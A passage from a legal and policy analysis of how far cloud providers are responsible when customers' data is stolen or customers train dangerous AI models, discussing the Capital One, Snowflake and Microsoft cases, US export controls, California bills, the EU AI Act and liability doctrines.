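Even a provider with perfect technical signals would not learn a model's purpose. Two developers could each rent 1,024 chips for 30 days and produce almost identical bills and power readings, even if one ended up with a model that translates contracts and the other with a model that is good at breaking into networks. Rahman and Tajdari count it as an advantage that their readings contain nothing about the data or the model, because this protects customers' privacy. But without that information, more accurate readings would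 not help a provider tell these two developers apart.

Access to the files would help a provider work out what a customer is training, but the provider still couldn't be sure. A folder of attack code might belong to a security company that is training a model to recognise attacks. A developer may also be unaware of a dangerous ability in its own model, so even an honest declaration of purpose could mislead the provider. Someone would have to test the finished weights to find such an ability, and those are among the files that AWS has generally promised not to open.

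## How do providers use the model to limit what they owe?

A provider that cannot tell what a customer is training has a fair excuse for not stopping it. Cloud companies have long made a related argument about stolen data, saying that the customer should answer for the theft because the thief got in through something the customer controlled. They are often right that the customer made a mistake, but the provider may still owe the victims something. Judges have several times let victims pursue claims against a cloud company they had never dealt with.

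### The Capital One breach

In March 2019, Paige Thompson copied personal information about roughly 106 million people from machines that the American bank Capital One rented from AWS. She had worked for AWS as a systems engineer in 2015 and 2016. The victims held or had applied for Capital One credit cards, and about six million lived in Canada. According to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, Thompson posted about the theft on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another user told Capital One, which called the FBI.

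*What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (Krebs on Security, 2019) cites a source close to the investigation who said the problem began partly with a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website. Capital One had misconfigured the firewall, so Thompson could use it to relay a request from outside to AWS's metadata service. This service gives each virtual machine information about itself and can issue it temporary login credentials. It treated the relayed request as coming from the firewall.

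Security specialists call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). The credentials let Thompson do whatever Capital One had permitted the firewall to do, which apparently included reading files that a firewall has no need to read. Capital One therefore controlled two of the three factors that the attack depended on, the firewall's settings and its permissions. AWS controlled the third, because it had built a metadata service that answered relayed requests.

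In early August, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon to ask about its part in the theft. In a passage that Compliance Alliance reproduced, he wrote that if several organisations make similar mistakes, it is time to ask whether the technology should be safer and whether its maker "shares responsibility for the breaches."

Stephen Schmidt, AWS's head of security, replied on 13 August. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes much of his letter. Schmidt wrote that "SSRF was not the primary factor" and blamed a misconfigured firewall "installed by Capital One", made worse by permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended. He added that an attacker who had got that far could have reached the data in several ways. He also said that AWS gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and sold its own firewall that could block it.

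Schmidt follows the shared-responsibility model closely here. He assigns each failure to whoever controlled the component, and he mentions AWS's component only to play down its importance. His claim about other routes may be true, but a safer metadata service would still have closed the route Thompson took.

Schmidt made a better argument when he said, according to CIO Dive, that only customers truly know "what they intended with resources under their control." A storage folder that anyone can read may be a serious leak or a company's public website, and AWS can't always tell which. AWS nevertheless promised to scan the public internet for customers' firewalls, look for signs of misconfiguration and warn the owners, even at the risk of warning them too often. It also promised to do more to help customers narrow their permissions. AWS took on some of the work of finding customers' mistakes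 without accepting that it was obliged to.

In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by failing to secure the servers. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, they argued that "Amazon shares some responsibility for the theft". Their strongest evidence was that AWS had not made protection against SSRF mandatory, although Google had done so in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and a researcher had publicly demonstrated the danger in 2014. The senators also produced a 2018 email in which a security expert urged Amazon to copy its competitors' protections. An Amazon official had replied that the company would consider the suggestion.

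AWS called the senators' claim "baseless" and repeated that Thompson had attacked a misconfigured Capital One firewall. The FTC confirmed only that it had received the letter. A month later, AWS released a new version of the metadata service that requires a token, which blocks many relayed requests of this kind. Customers had to opt in, so those who kept the old version remained exposed.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for failing to set up effective risk assessments before it moved major systems to the cloud, and for failing to fix the deficiencies in time. This supports AWS's view that a customer cannot transfer its duties to the provider along with its data. But the OCC was penalising the bank's risk management, so the fine doesn't show whether AWS had done enough.

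### The American lawsuits

Victims filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon, and a judicial panel sent the suits to one federal court in Virginia. The victims had given their information to Capital One and had no direct dealings with AWS. Both companies asked the judge to dismiss the whole case.

On 18 September 2020, the judge rejected most of their arguments, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). Claims of negligence, unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit) and breach of contract could go ahead "in part or in full", according to Mealey's (2020), a legal news service. The ruling did not find that Amazon had done anything wrong, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts could support a claim.

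The negligence claim clearly survived against Amazon, because Amazon joined Capital One the following month in asking the judge to reconsider his ruling on it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020) reports Capital One's argument that, until the ruling, Virginia's negligence law had covered only physical injury and not economic losses like those of the breach victims. The judge refused to reconsider, but he later agreed to put the question to Virginia's Supreme Court, which declined to take it. The contract claims mattered less to Amazon because they rested largely on what Capital One had promised its cardholders. The plaintiffs sought an early judgment on those claims only against Capital One.

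Amazon tried again in July 2021, asking for summary judgment on every claim. A judge grants summary judgment if the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. By then the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed more than 350,000 of the companies' documents and questioned dozens of their witnesses. According to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021), the plaintiffs answered that Amazon had taken on a duty of reasonable care towards the victims, and that it should have known about the threats to Capital One's data and made sure its networks were secure.

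The judge heard a full day of argument in September but had not ruled when the parties settled in December. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) describes a fund of $190 million for about 98 million people. That is about $1.94 per person before legal fees, but a victim with documented losses could claim up to $25,000. Capital One also promised to change its security practices.

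The settlement ended the case before anyone decided whether Amazon had been negligent. Amazon had argued at every stage that it did not belong in the case, but it still went through more than a year and a half of litigation after the plaintiffs filed their joint complaint. A company of Amazon's size can afford this. For a smaller cloud provider, failing to get a case dismissed early could be almost as damaging as losing it.

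### The same breach in Canada

Amazon set out its position most fully in Quebec, where a victim named Michael Royer asked permission to bring a class action. According to the Quebec Superior Court's *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2023), Amazon said it had no legal relationship with the victims and had promised them nothing. It said it dealt only with Capital One, which had collected the information and decided to store it with AWS. Amazon therefore argued that Quebec's privacy law applied only to whoever controls the data, and that Capital One alone was liable.

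The judge was not persuaded, because Quebec's law requires any business that keeps personal information to take reasonable measures to protect it, even if the business has no contract with the people concerned. Amazon relied on guidance from Canada's privacy commissioner that a company remains responsible for information it passes to someone else. The judge accepted the guidance but said it does not free the company that receives the information from responsibility. He thought it plausible that Amazon owed the victims a duty, and saw a "real possibility" that a court would eventually find it at fault.

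On this view, two companies can both be responsible to the same victim for the same breach. This is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's principle of one accountable party for each activity, unless the bank's mistake and the host's mistake count as separate activities. The Quebec judge did not need to separate them so clearly. He noted that each company had blamed the other more than once, and that both might have contributed.

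Some of his other reasons are weaker. He thought Amazon might be "at the origin" of the incident because Thompson had worked there, but she had left years earlier, and in Amazon's account the attack depended on Capital One's settings, not on inside access. He also read AWS's promise of "Superior Cloud Protection" as addressed to the Canadian public, although the passage is addressed to AWS's customers. He later rejected the claim that Amazon had misled consumers, partly because Amazon offered its services only to Capital One.

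Both sides appealed, and the Quebec Court of Appeal ruled in February 2025. Amazon then asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case, which suggests that the appeal went at least partly against Amazon. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2026.

Amazon did better in Ontario, where a judge in 2021 struck out a proposed class action against it and Capital One as "doomed to fail". The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld his decision in *Del Giudice v. Thompson* (2024). The plaintiffs had advanced 19 legal theories and turned an ordinary breach claim into a demand for $240 billion. One theory was that the companies had themselves intruded on the victims' privacy, which the courts rejected because a company does not commit an intrusion by failing to prevent someone else's. The Supreme Court of Canada (2024) declined to hear a further appeal.

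Amazon won, but the result hardly supports the shared-responsibility model, because the claims against Capital One failed too. The Quebec judge attributed the Ontario result largely to procedural issues. In British Columbia, another plaintiff sued only Capital One, and in 2022 a judge allowed that class action to proceed.

Other American courts have let victims sue companies that held their data for someone else. In October 2024, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a negligence claim against Accellion, which sold software for transferring files securely. Inside Class Actions reports in *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) that the court found it plausible that Accellion owed a duty to the consumers whose information was in the files. In a South Carolina case described by the law firm WBK, a cloud provider argued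 after a ransom attack that it owed no duty to its clients' customers, but the judge let their claims of negligence and gross negligence continue. Both sets of plaintiffs alleged failures in the company's own software or security program, so these cases are easier for victims than one that starts with a customer's misconfigured firewall.

### Snowflake and its customers' passwords

Five years after the Capital One breach, the data-storage company Snowflake faced a similar dispute over a much simpler attack. In the spring of 2024, criminals logged in to the Snowflake accounts of companies including AT&T and Ticketmaster with passwords that they or others had stolen earlier, often using malware on an employee's or contractor's computer. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts, said in June that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. The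 accounts the criminals entered did not use multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in.

Snowflake first said it had found no evidence of a flaw or breach in its own platform. This described the attacks fairly, since customers chose who had an account and some had not changed passwords for years. Under the shared-responsibility model, customers are responsible for controlling access to their data even when the provider supplies finished software.

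But Snowflake controlled how easy it was to do that job badly. It offered multi-factor authentication without requiring it. In July 2024, it let customers' administrators require multi-factor authentication for all their users, and that October it began requiring it by default for people who signed in with passwords on new accounts. It later announced that it would stop accepting a password alone on older accounts too. These changes were consistent with what Snowflake had said about the thefts, but they showed that it could have prevented many of its customers' mistakes by requiring multi-factor authentication sooner, much as AWS could have changed its metadata service before 2019.

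The victims sued both Snowflake and its customers, and in October 2024 a judicial panel gathered many of the lawsuits in a federal court in Montana. AT&T agreed in 2025 to pay $177 million to settle claims over two separate breaches, one of which involved its Snowflake account. As in the Capital One case, the customer's settlement compensates victims but leaves open what the provider owed them.

Snowflake and AWS have a good defence of the boundary itself. A customer that knows it is responsible for passwords and permissions can fix them the same day without waiting for the provider. If the division were vague, each company might assume that the other was dealing with the problem. Customers also cause many breaches. AWSInsider's *Capital One Data Hack Leads to AWS Lawsuit* (2019) observed that investigators typically trace leaks of data stored on AWS to users' misconfigurations, not to flaws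 in the platform. The problem arises when a provider also uses the boundary to answer a different question, whether it could have made the customer's mistake less likely or less harmful.

### Microsoft's stolen key

Sometimes the failure is in a part of the system the provider is responsible for, and even a careful customer can do almost nothing about it. In 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, which prove that a user has already signed in. The forged tokens gave the group access to email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and the group read it.

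Strong passwords would not have helped, because the forged passes skipped the login. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let it open the accounts of businesses and governments. The State Department discovered the intrusion in detailed logs that it paid extra for. Customers without those logs had little chance of noticing. Microsoft later made more logging available at no extra charge.

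The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped regularly replacing this type of key, and it still could not say how or when the hackers had obtained the one they used. The Board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months.

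Here the shared-responsibility model clearly makes the provider responsible. But it gave customers no way to discover the weakness beforehand, and the Board did not award anyone compensation in its findings. A customer whose own mistake causes a breach may face regulators, lawsuits and the cost of notifying victims. When the provider makes the mistake, the customer has to rely on the contract. Standard cloud contracts cap what the provider must pay, so the customer may bear an unfair share of the losses even if the security tasks were divided fairly.

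### Applying these arguments to a trained model

Each of these disputes began with stolen data, which the shared-responsibility model covers. None concerned an AI model that a customer had trained. If the hospital in the earlier example sued AWS over a model that a small developer had trained on AWS and released, AWS could still reuse most of what it said about Capital One. Its position would be stronger on some points and weaker on others.

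AWS would have a stronger argument than Amazon had in Quebec that it has no legal relationship with the victim. Amazon struggled with this argument because Royer's information may have been on its servers, and a statute protects information wherever a business keeps it. AWS never held anything belonging to the hospital, so a privacy law of this kind would give the hospital no claim over the training run, though it might help patients bring claims against whoever held their stolen records.

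AWS could also argue, more convincingly than in 2019, that the customer made the decisive choice. In 2019, AWS's own metadata service helped Thompson obtain the credentials she used. The developer chose to publish the weights without any comparable failure by AWS, whose machines worked as they should. AWS would probably also say that the gang would have used another model, an argument that resembles Schmidt's point about other routes to the data.

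In the Virginia dispute over economic loss, Capital One and Amazon objected that the breach victims had suffered no physical injury. If an attack shut down a hospital's equipment and harmed patients, that objection would not apply to them.

The senators emphasized the 2018 email because it suggested that Amazon knew about the weakness and had time to fix it. The day-12 warning in the earlier example would be more specific, since it would name the customer and the intended targets.

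The comparison with competitors would probably favour AWS for now. In 2019, the senators could say that Google and Microsoft already protected their customers against SSRF. The hospital would need to point to a large provider that routinely tests the models its customers train on rented machines, and the AWS, Google and Microsoft contracts and policies discussed earlier don't commit them to such testing. If one provider began testing, victims could cite it as the standard the others had failed to meet, which gives each provider a reason not to be the first.

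## What does the law require of the company that rents out the computers?

If the law required the same checks of every provider, none would have to adopt them before its competitors did. At the start of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act required a company that only rents out computers to find out whether a customer's model is dangerous. US export controls came closest to a general duty to check customers, but they mainly concern where a customer has its headquarters. Some of the measures below bind companies today, and others are only guidance, proposals or failed bills.

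| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | When it applies | What it asks of a company that rents out machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to AI chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Large amounts of computing for companies based in China and other restricted countries | Get a licence and check customers |
| US statement on training AI models | Guidance from May 2025 | Training that may serve weapons programmes or military intelligence | Get a licence where the rules require one, and do not look away |
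| US rule on identifying cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never final | Foreign customers | Verify identities and report large training runs |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Bill | Remote use of controlled technology | Would let the government require licences |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Customers with enough computing for a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Identify customers, keep records and be able to shut them down |
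| California and New York laws on frontier AI | California's in force; New York's due on 1 January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | 10²³ FLOP in guidance, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ | Nothing, unless it also puts a model on the market |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Defective products, including software | Pay compensation if it made the product or a defective part |

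### The proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a know-your-customer rule for the cloud. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American companies that sell IaaS to verify who their foreign customers were and to tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

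A provider would have had to collect a name, an address, contact details, a source of payment and IP addresses from everyone who applied for an account, partly to work out who was foreign. It would then have had to verify the identities of its foreign customers and of any foreigner who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. BIS would have let each provider choose its own methods, as long as they supported a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. A provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have asked for an exemption.

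Providers would have had to file each training report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. The report would have named the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip. It would also have described how the customer protected its weights and any recent security incidents that exposed them. It would not have had to cover safety tests, so officials could have known that a large model was coming but not what it could do.

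BIS left the exact definition of a large model to later rules. The executive order behind this part of the proposal had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so AWS would probably not have had to report the small developer's run even if the developer was foreign. AWS would not have had to report an American developer's run, whatever its size.

One of BIS's examples shows how a provider could acquire the duty to report partway through a job. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the planned model doesn't meet the definition that triggers reporting. During training, the company learns more about what the model can do and comes to believe that it will meet the definition, so the company must report it. The maximum civil penalty for a violation would have been $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.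 For a $2.2 million rental, that is about $4.4 million.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. Order 13984, issued in January 2021, called for the identity checks. Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for the training reports and for similar identity checks by foreign resellers. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records that revocation but extends for another year the national emergency that supports Order 13984, which remains in effect.

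The Commerce Department's rule is only a proposal, so it isn't binding, and it seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

### Export controls on rented chips

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in a data centre in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the seller did not send the user any goods, software or technology.

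BIS began to narrow the gap in May 2025 with a policy statement. It warned that companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train AI models for a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS, 2025). This applied only if the supplier knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same could apply when a cloud provider used chips it already owned for such training, or when a US person supported it.

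The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that this statement and the documents published with it are not regulations, but they increase the checks the government expects from companies. The statement interprets rules that already bind companies, so ignoring it carries some risk. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that help with such training on its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. Being listed restricts a company's access to American technology, which could be worse than a fine for a data centre that depends on Nvidia chips.

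In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chips. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Unlike the 2025 guidance, the rule applies whatever the customer's purpose.

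The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's performance in these units, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100s in the earlier example, working with 16-bit numbers, the sums are:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

1,024 chips × 15,824 ≈ 16.2 million units

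If the small developer had a parent company in Beijing, its order would exceed the limit by about a third. The eight-chip fine-tune would reach only about 1% of the limit. The limit measures how much computing power the customer can use at once, so on its face a long rental counts no more than a short one.

The rule counts data centres together if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them, so a customer cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading its work over several such sites. But if the developer rented 256 chips from each of four unrelated companies, each company would supply only about 4 million units, and perhaps none of them would need a licence.

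Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. A data centre operator in Malaysia might therefore have to ask an American-owned customer who it is training its model for. Operators that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

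These duties fall on the companies that supply the chips and on those that hold them after export, including foreign cloud providers. They apply to exports and to changes of use within foreign countries, so they most directly affect data centres outside the United States. They less obviously apply to AWS when it rents out machines in Virginia that never left the country.

BIS may not have the power to do all this. The Remote Access Security Act would expressly extend export controls to remote use, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The House has passed versions of the bill, but in mid-November 2026 WilmerHale still described it as proposed. A company that challenged the rule could use BIS's earlier position against the agency. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the rule's claims about the legality of older rental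 arrangements are contestable.

An earlier rule comes closer to regulating the trained model itself. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to consider them case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires an applicant to describe how the recipient will check its customers and to list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the recipient will not pass weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. It must also keep military and weapons users from remotely using any algorithm trained on the chips.

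The condition gives the host some responsibility for where the weights go, but it applies only to certain licensed exports, and it concerns who receives the model rather than what the model can do. The November rule removed a separate export classification for model weights. That classification was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

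The small developer could pass all these checks. If it is an American or French company working for itself, AWS can confirm where it is headquartered without learning whether its model could help someone break into a hospital's computer systems.

### What California nearly required

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have given compute providers safety duties. Most of the bill was about developers, but one part covered anyone who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for the state's attorney general and be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train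 or run models.

Providers already reserve the right to cut customers off, as the AWS contract shows. Under this last requirement, the operator would also have needed the technical means to do so quickly. SB 1047 would have left it to the developer to test whether its model could enable critical harms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would not have helped much in the hospital example. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train, and the small developer's run used about 1% of that computing and cost about 2% as much. The bill also covered fine-tuning, but only above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million. The customer with eight chips would have needed more than 100,000 times as much computing to reach the computing threshold.

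California and New York later passed frontier AI laws that put safety duties only on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train, or begin to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of frontier models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties under these laws for models they develop themselves, but neither law covers a company just because it rents computers to another developer.

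### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. The small developer is a provider if it makes its weights available in Europe. AWS is a cloud provider but not a provider in the Act's sense, because it neither developed the model nor released it.

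The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this reading. If one company develops a model and uploads it to another company's online repository, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider. The same should hold when the other company supplies chips instead of storage. A cloud company could still take on a provider's duties in other ways, for instance by paying a contractor to build a model and selling it under its own brand.

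In the guidelines, the Commission also gives a rough test, treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training the small developer's language model took about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times that threshold. The developer must therefore publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless it releases the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence.

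None of this requires the developer to look for dangerous abilities. That duty applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's run used about a tenth of that. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities, but it would first have to become aware of the model.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of a model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company cannot find out how much computing the original used, and the original posed no systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The one-day job on eight chips used about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,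 roughly 1/120 of that threshold. A customer could make a public model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties, and the company that rented out the chips would be even less likely to have them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which might interpret the law differently.

Two parts of the Act may still affect cloud companies through their contracts. The first requires makers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its machines must therefore answer to regulators for the security of a data center it does not control. It can meet this duty only by getting promises and evidence from its cloud provider, so large developers have a reason to demand more than the standard terms.

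Article 25 creates a more direct duty, but for a different kind of product, high-risk AI systems such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. A company that supplies tools, services or components for such a system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Act's introductory text mentions services for training and testing models, so a managed training service could well fall under this article. It is less clear whether renting out plain machines does.

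Even if they do, Article 25 would require AWS to cooperate with a maker that has to comply with the high-risk rules, not to evaluate the small developer's model. Most of those rules had not yet begun to apply in December 2026. A general-purpose model that a gang downloads and uses to break into computer networks does not become a high-risk system under the Act merely because it is dangerous.

### Can the hospital sue in the United States?

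Regulators' rules are only part of the law. The hospital never agreed to the rental contract, so the contract does not limit what the hospital can claim. American courts have long held that a company can owe a duty of care to someone it has no contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable to a driver injured when a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

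To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that AWS owed it a duty of care, that AWS breached that duty, and that the breach caused its losses. Duty is the hardest of these to show, because American law does not generally require a company to stop one person from harming another unless it has a special relationship with one of them. Capital One's customers could argue that Amazon owed them a duty because it kept their information on its machines, but the hospital cannot make that argument.

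The hospital might rely instead on negligent entrustment. Under this doctrine, someone who hands over a car or a gun can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. The day-12 warning makes the comparison more plausible, because without it AWS would have no particular reason to expect the developer to use its computers dangerously. But the doctrine developed around objects that leave their owner's possession, and AWS would answer that its chips never left its building and that the gang never touched them.

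A claim that AWS aided the attack would be weaker, judging by two Supreme Court decisions. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group much like their other users, and the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

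*Cox v. Sony* (2026) had the same result under copyright law. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is not liable for its customers' infringement merely because it knows about it. The company is liable only if it intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the company encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it.

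AWS offers the same machines to developers of translation software and developers of attack software, so its position is much like Cox's. If AWS ignored the warning on day 12, it would be acting with knowledge, but these cases suggest that this alone would not make it an accomplice. It might become one if its engineers helped tune the model for breaking into hospitals. In *Taamneh*, the Court also left room for liability where a company provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to helping with an attack. No court has yet decided whether a thousand AI chips are dangerous in that sense.

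Neither decision settles an ordinary negligence claim. One interpreted a terrorism statute and the other dealt with copyright, and negligence does not require proof that the defendant meant to help. AWS might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. The hospital would reply that its claim concerns the supply of computing power, and it is unclear which argument a court would accept.

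### Can it sue in Europe?

In the European Union, AWS could invoke the Digital Services Act, which limits the liability of companies that store information for their customers. A host is not liable for illegal content or activity that it does not actually know about. If someone seeks damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or disable access to it.

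This fits stored weights better than a training run, which involves far more than storage. Under the Act, knowledge also matters only if the content or activity is illegal. If no law forbids a model that is good at finding security flaws, AWS would keep its protection even if it knew about the model. Losing the protection does not by itself make a host liable, because the hospital would still need a claim under a member state's law.

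The same Act requires a host to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty matters more on day 12. A credible warning that a customer is preparing an attack on a hospital would probably trigger it, since such attacks can endanger patients. AWS would then have to report what it knew, but this part of the Act does not require it to stop the run.

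The EU has also rewritten its law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A manufacturer cannot limit this liability by contract, or escape it by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. AI Verify Foundation had pointed to this directive and another, on liability for AI, when both were unfinished, as laws that might help people harmed by AI. The Commission withdrew the AI liability directive in 2025.

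The hospital could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. A patient injured when the attack disabled a ventilator could try, but would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is hard to say how much safety that is for a model that follows instructions well. The developer might also avoid liability if it published the weights as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity.

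AWS is less likely to be liable than the developer. The directive covers the makers of defective components, including digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. A downloaded model runs without the machines that trained it, so the training service is probably not a component. A company that runs the model for users is more likely to be liable, because the product may stop working without that service. Even then, it would be liable only if the service were defective, and in the example AWS's machines worked as they should.

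### The advantage of not knowing

Many of these rules depend on what a company knows, which can give it a reason not to look. Suppose a cloud provider's safety team reviews unusual projects and finds that a customer is training a model on attack code. The provider must decide whether this is legitimate research. If it decides wrongly and the model later helps with an attack, the victim's lawyers will ask why it let the training continue. In Europe, the provider may have to act quickly to keep its liability protection as a host. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, a discovery about a foreign customer's model could have triggered a 15-day reporting deadline.

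The second provider never looks, so it has nothing to decide. It also saves the cost of a safety team and doesn't annoy innocent customers. Under a rule that depends only on actual knowledge, it is better off in every respect, even though its customers may be just as dangerous.

Lawmakers have tried to reduce this problem in two ways. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. This makes investigating safer, but it does not protect a host that finds something illegal and leaves it alone. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so a company may usually choose not to look at all.

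The other approach is to count deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. US export rules are stricter on companies. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains that the rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a fact exists, so the government does not always need to prove that a company took steps to avoid the truth. BIS's 2024 proposal used a similar definition, under which officials could infer awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. In its 2025 statement, BIS told exporters that they may not "self-blind".

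These definitions cover a provider that has a specific suspicion and avoids confirming it. If AWS received the warning on day 12 and told its staff not to open any more emails about the developer, it could hardly claim ignorance. The definitions are harder to apply to a provider that never had a suspicion. A small company that rents 1,024 chips and pays its bills looks like many others, and "reason to know" in negligent entrustment does not usually require anyone to investigate.

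A provider also sometimes has a legitimate reason for not knowing what a customer is doing, such as its own promise of privacy or the customer's use of confidential computing. A court would probably not treat either as a deliberate attempt to avoid learning about one dangerous model.

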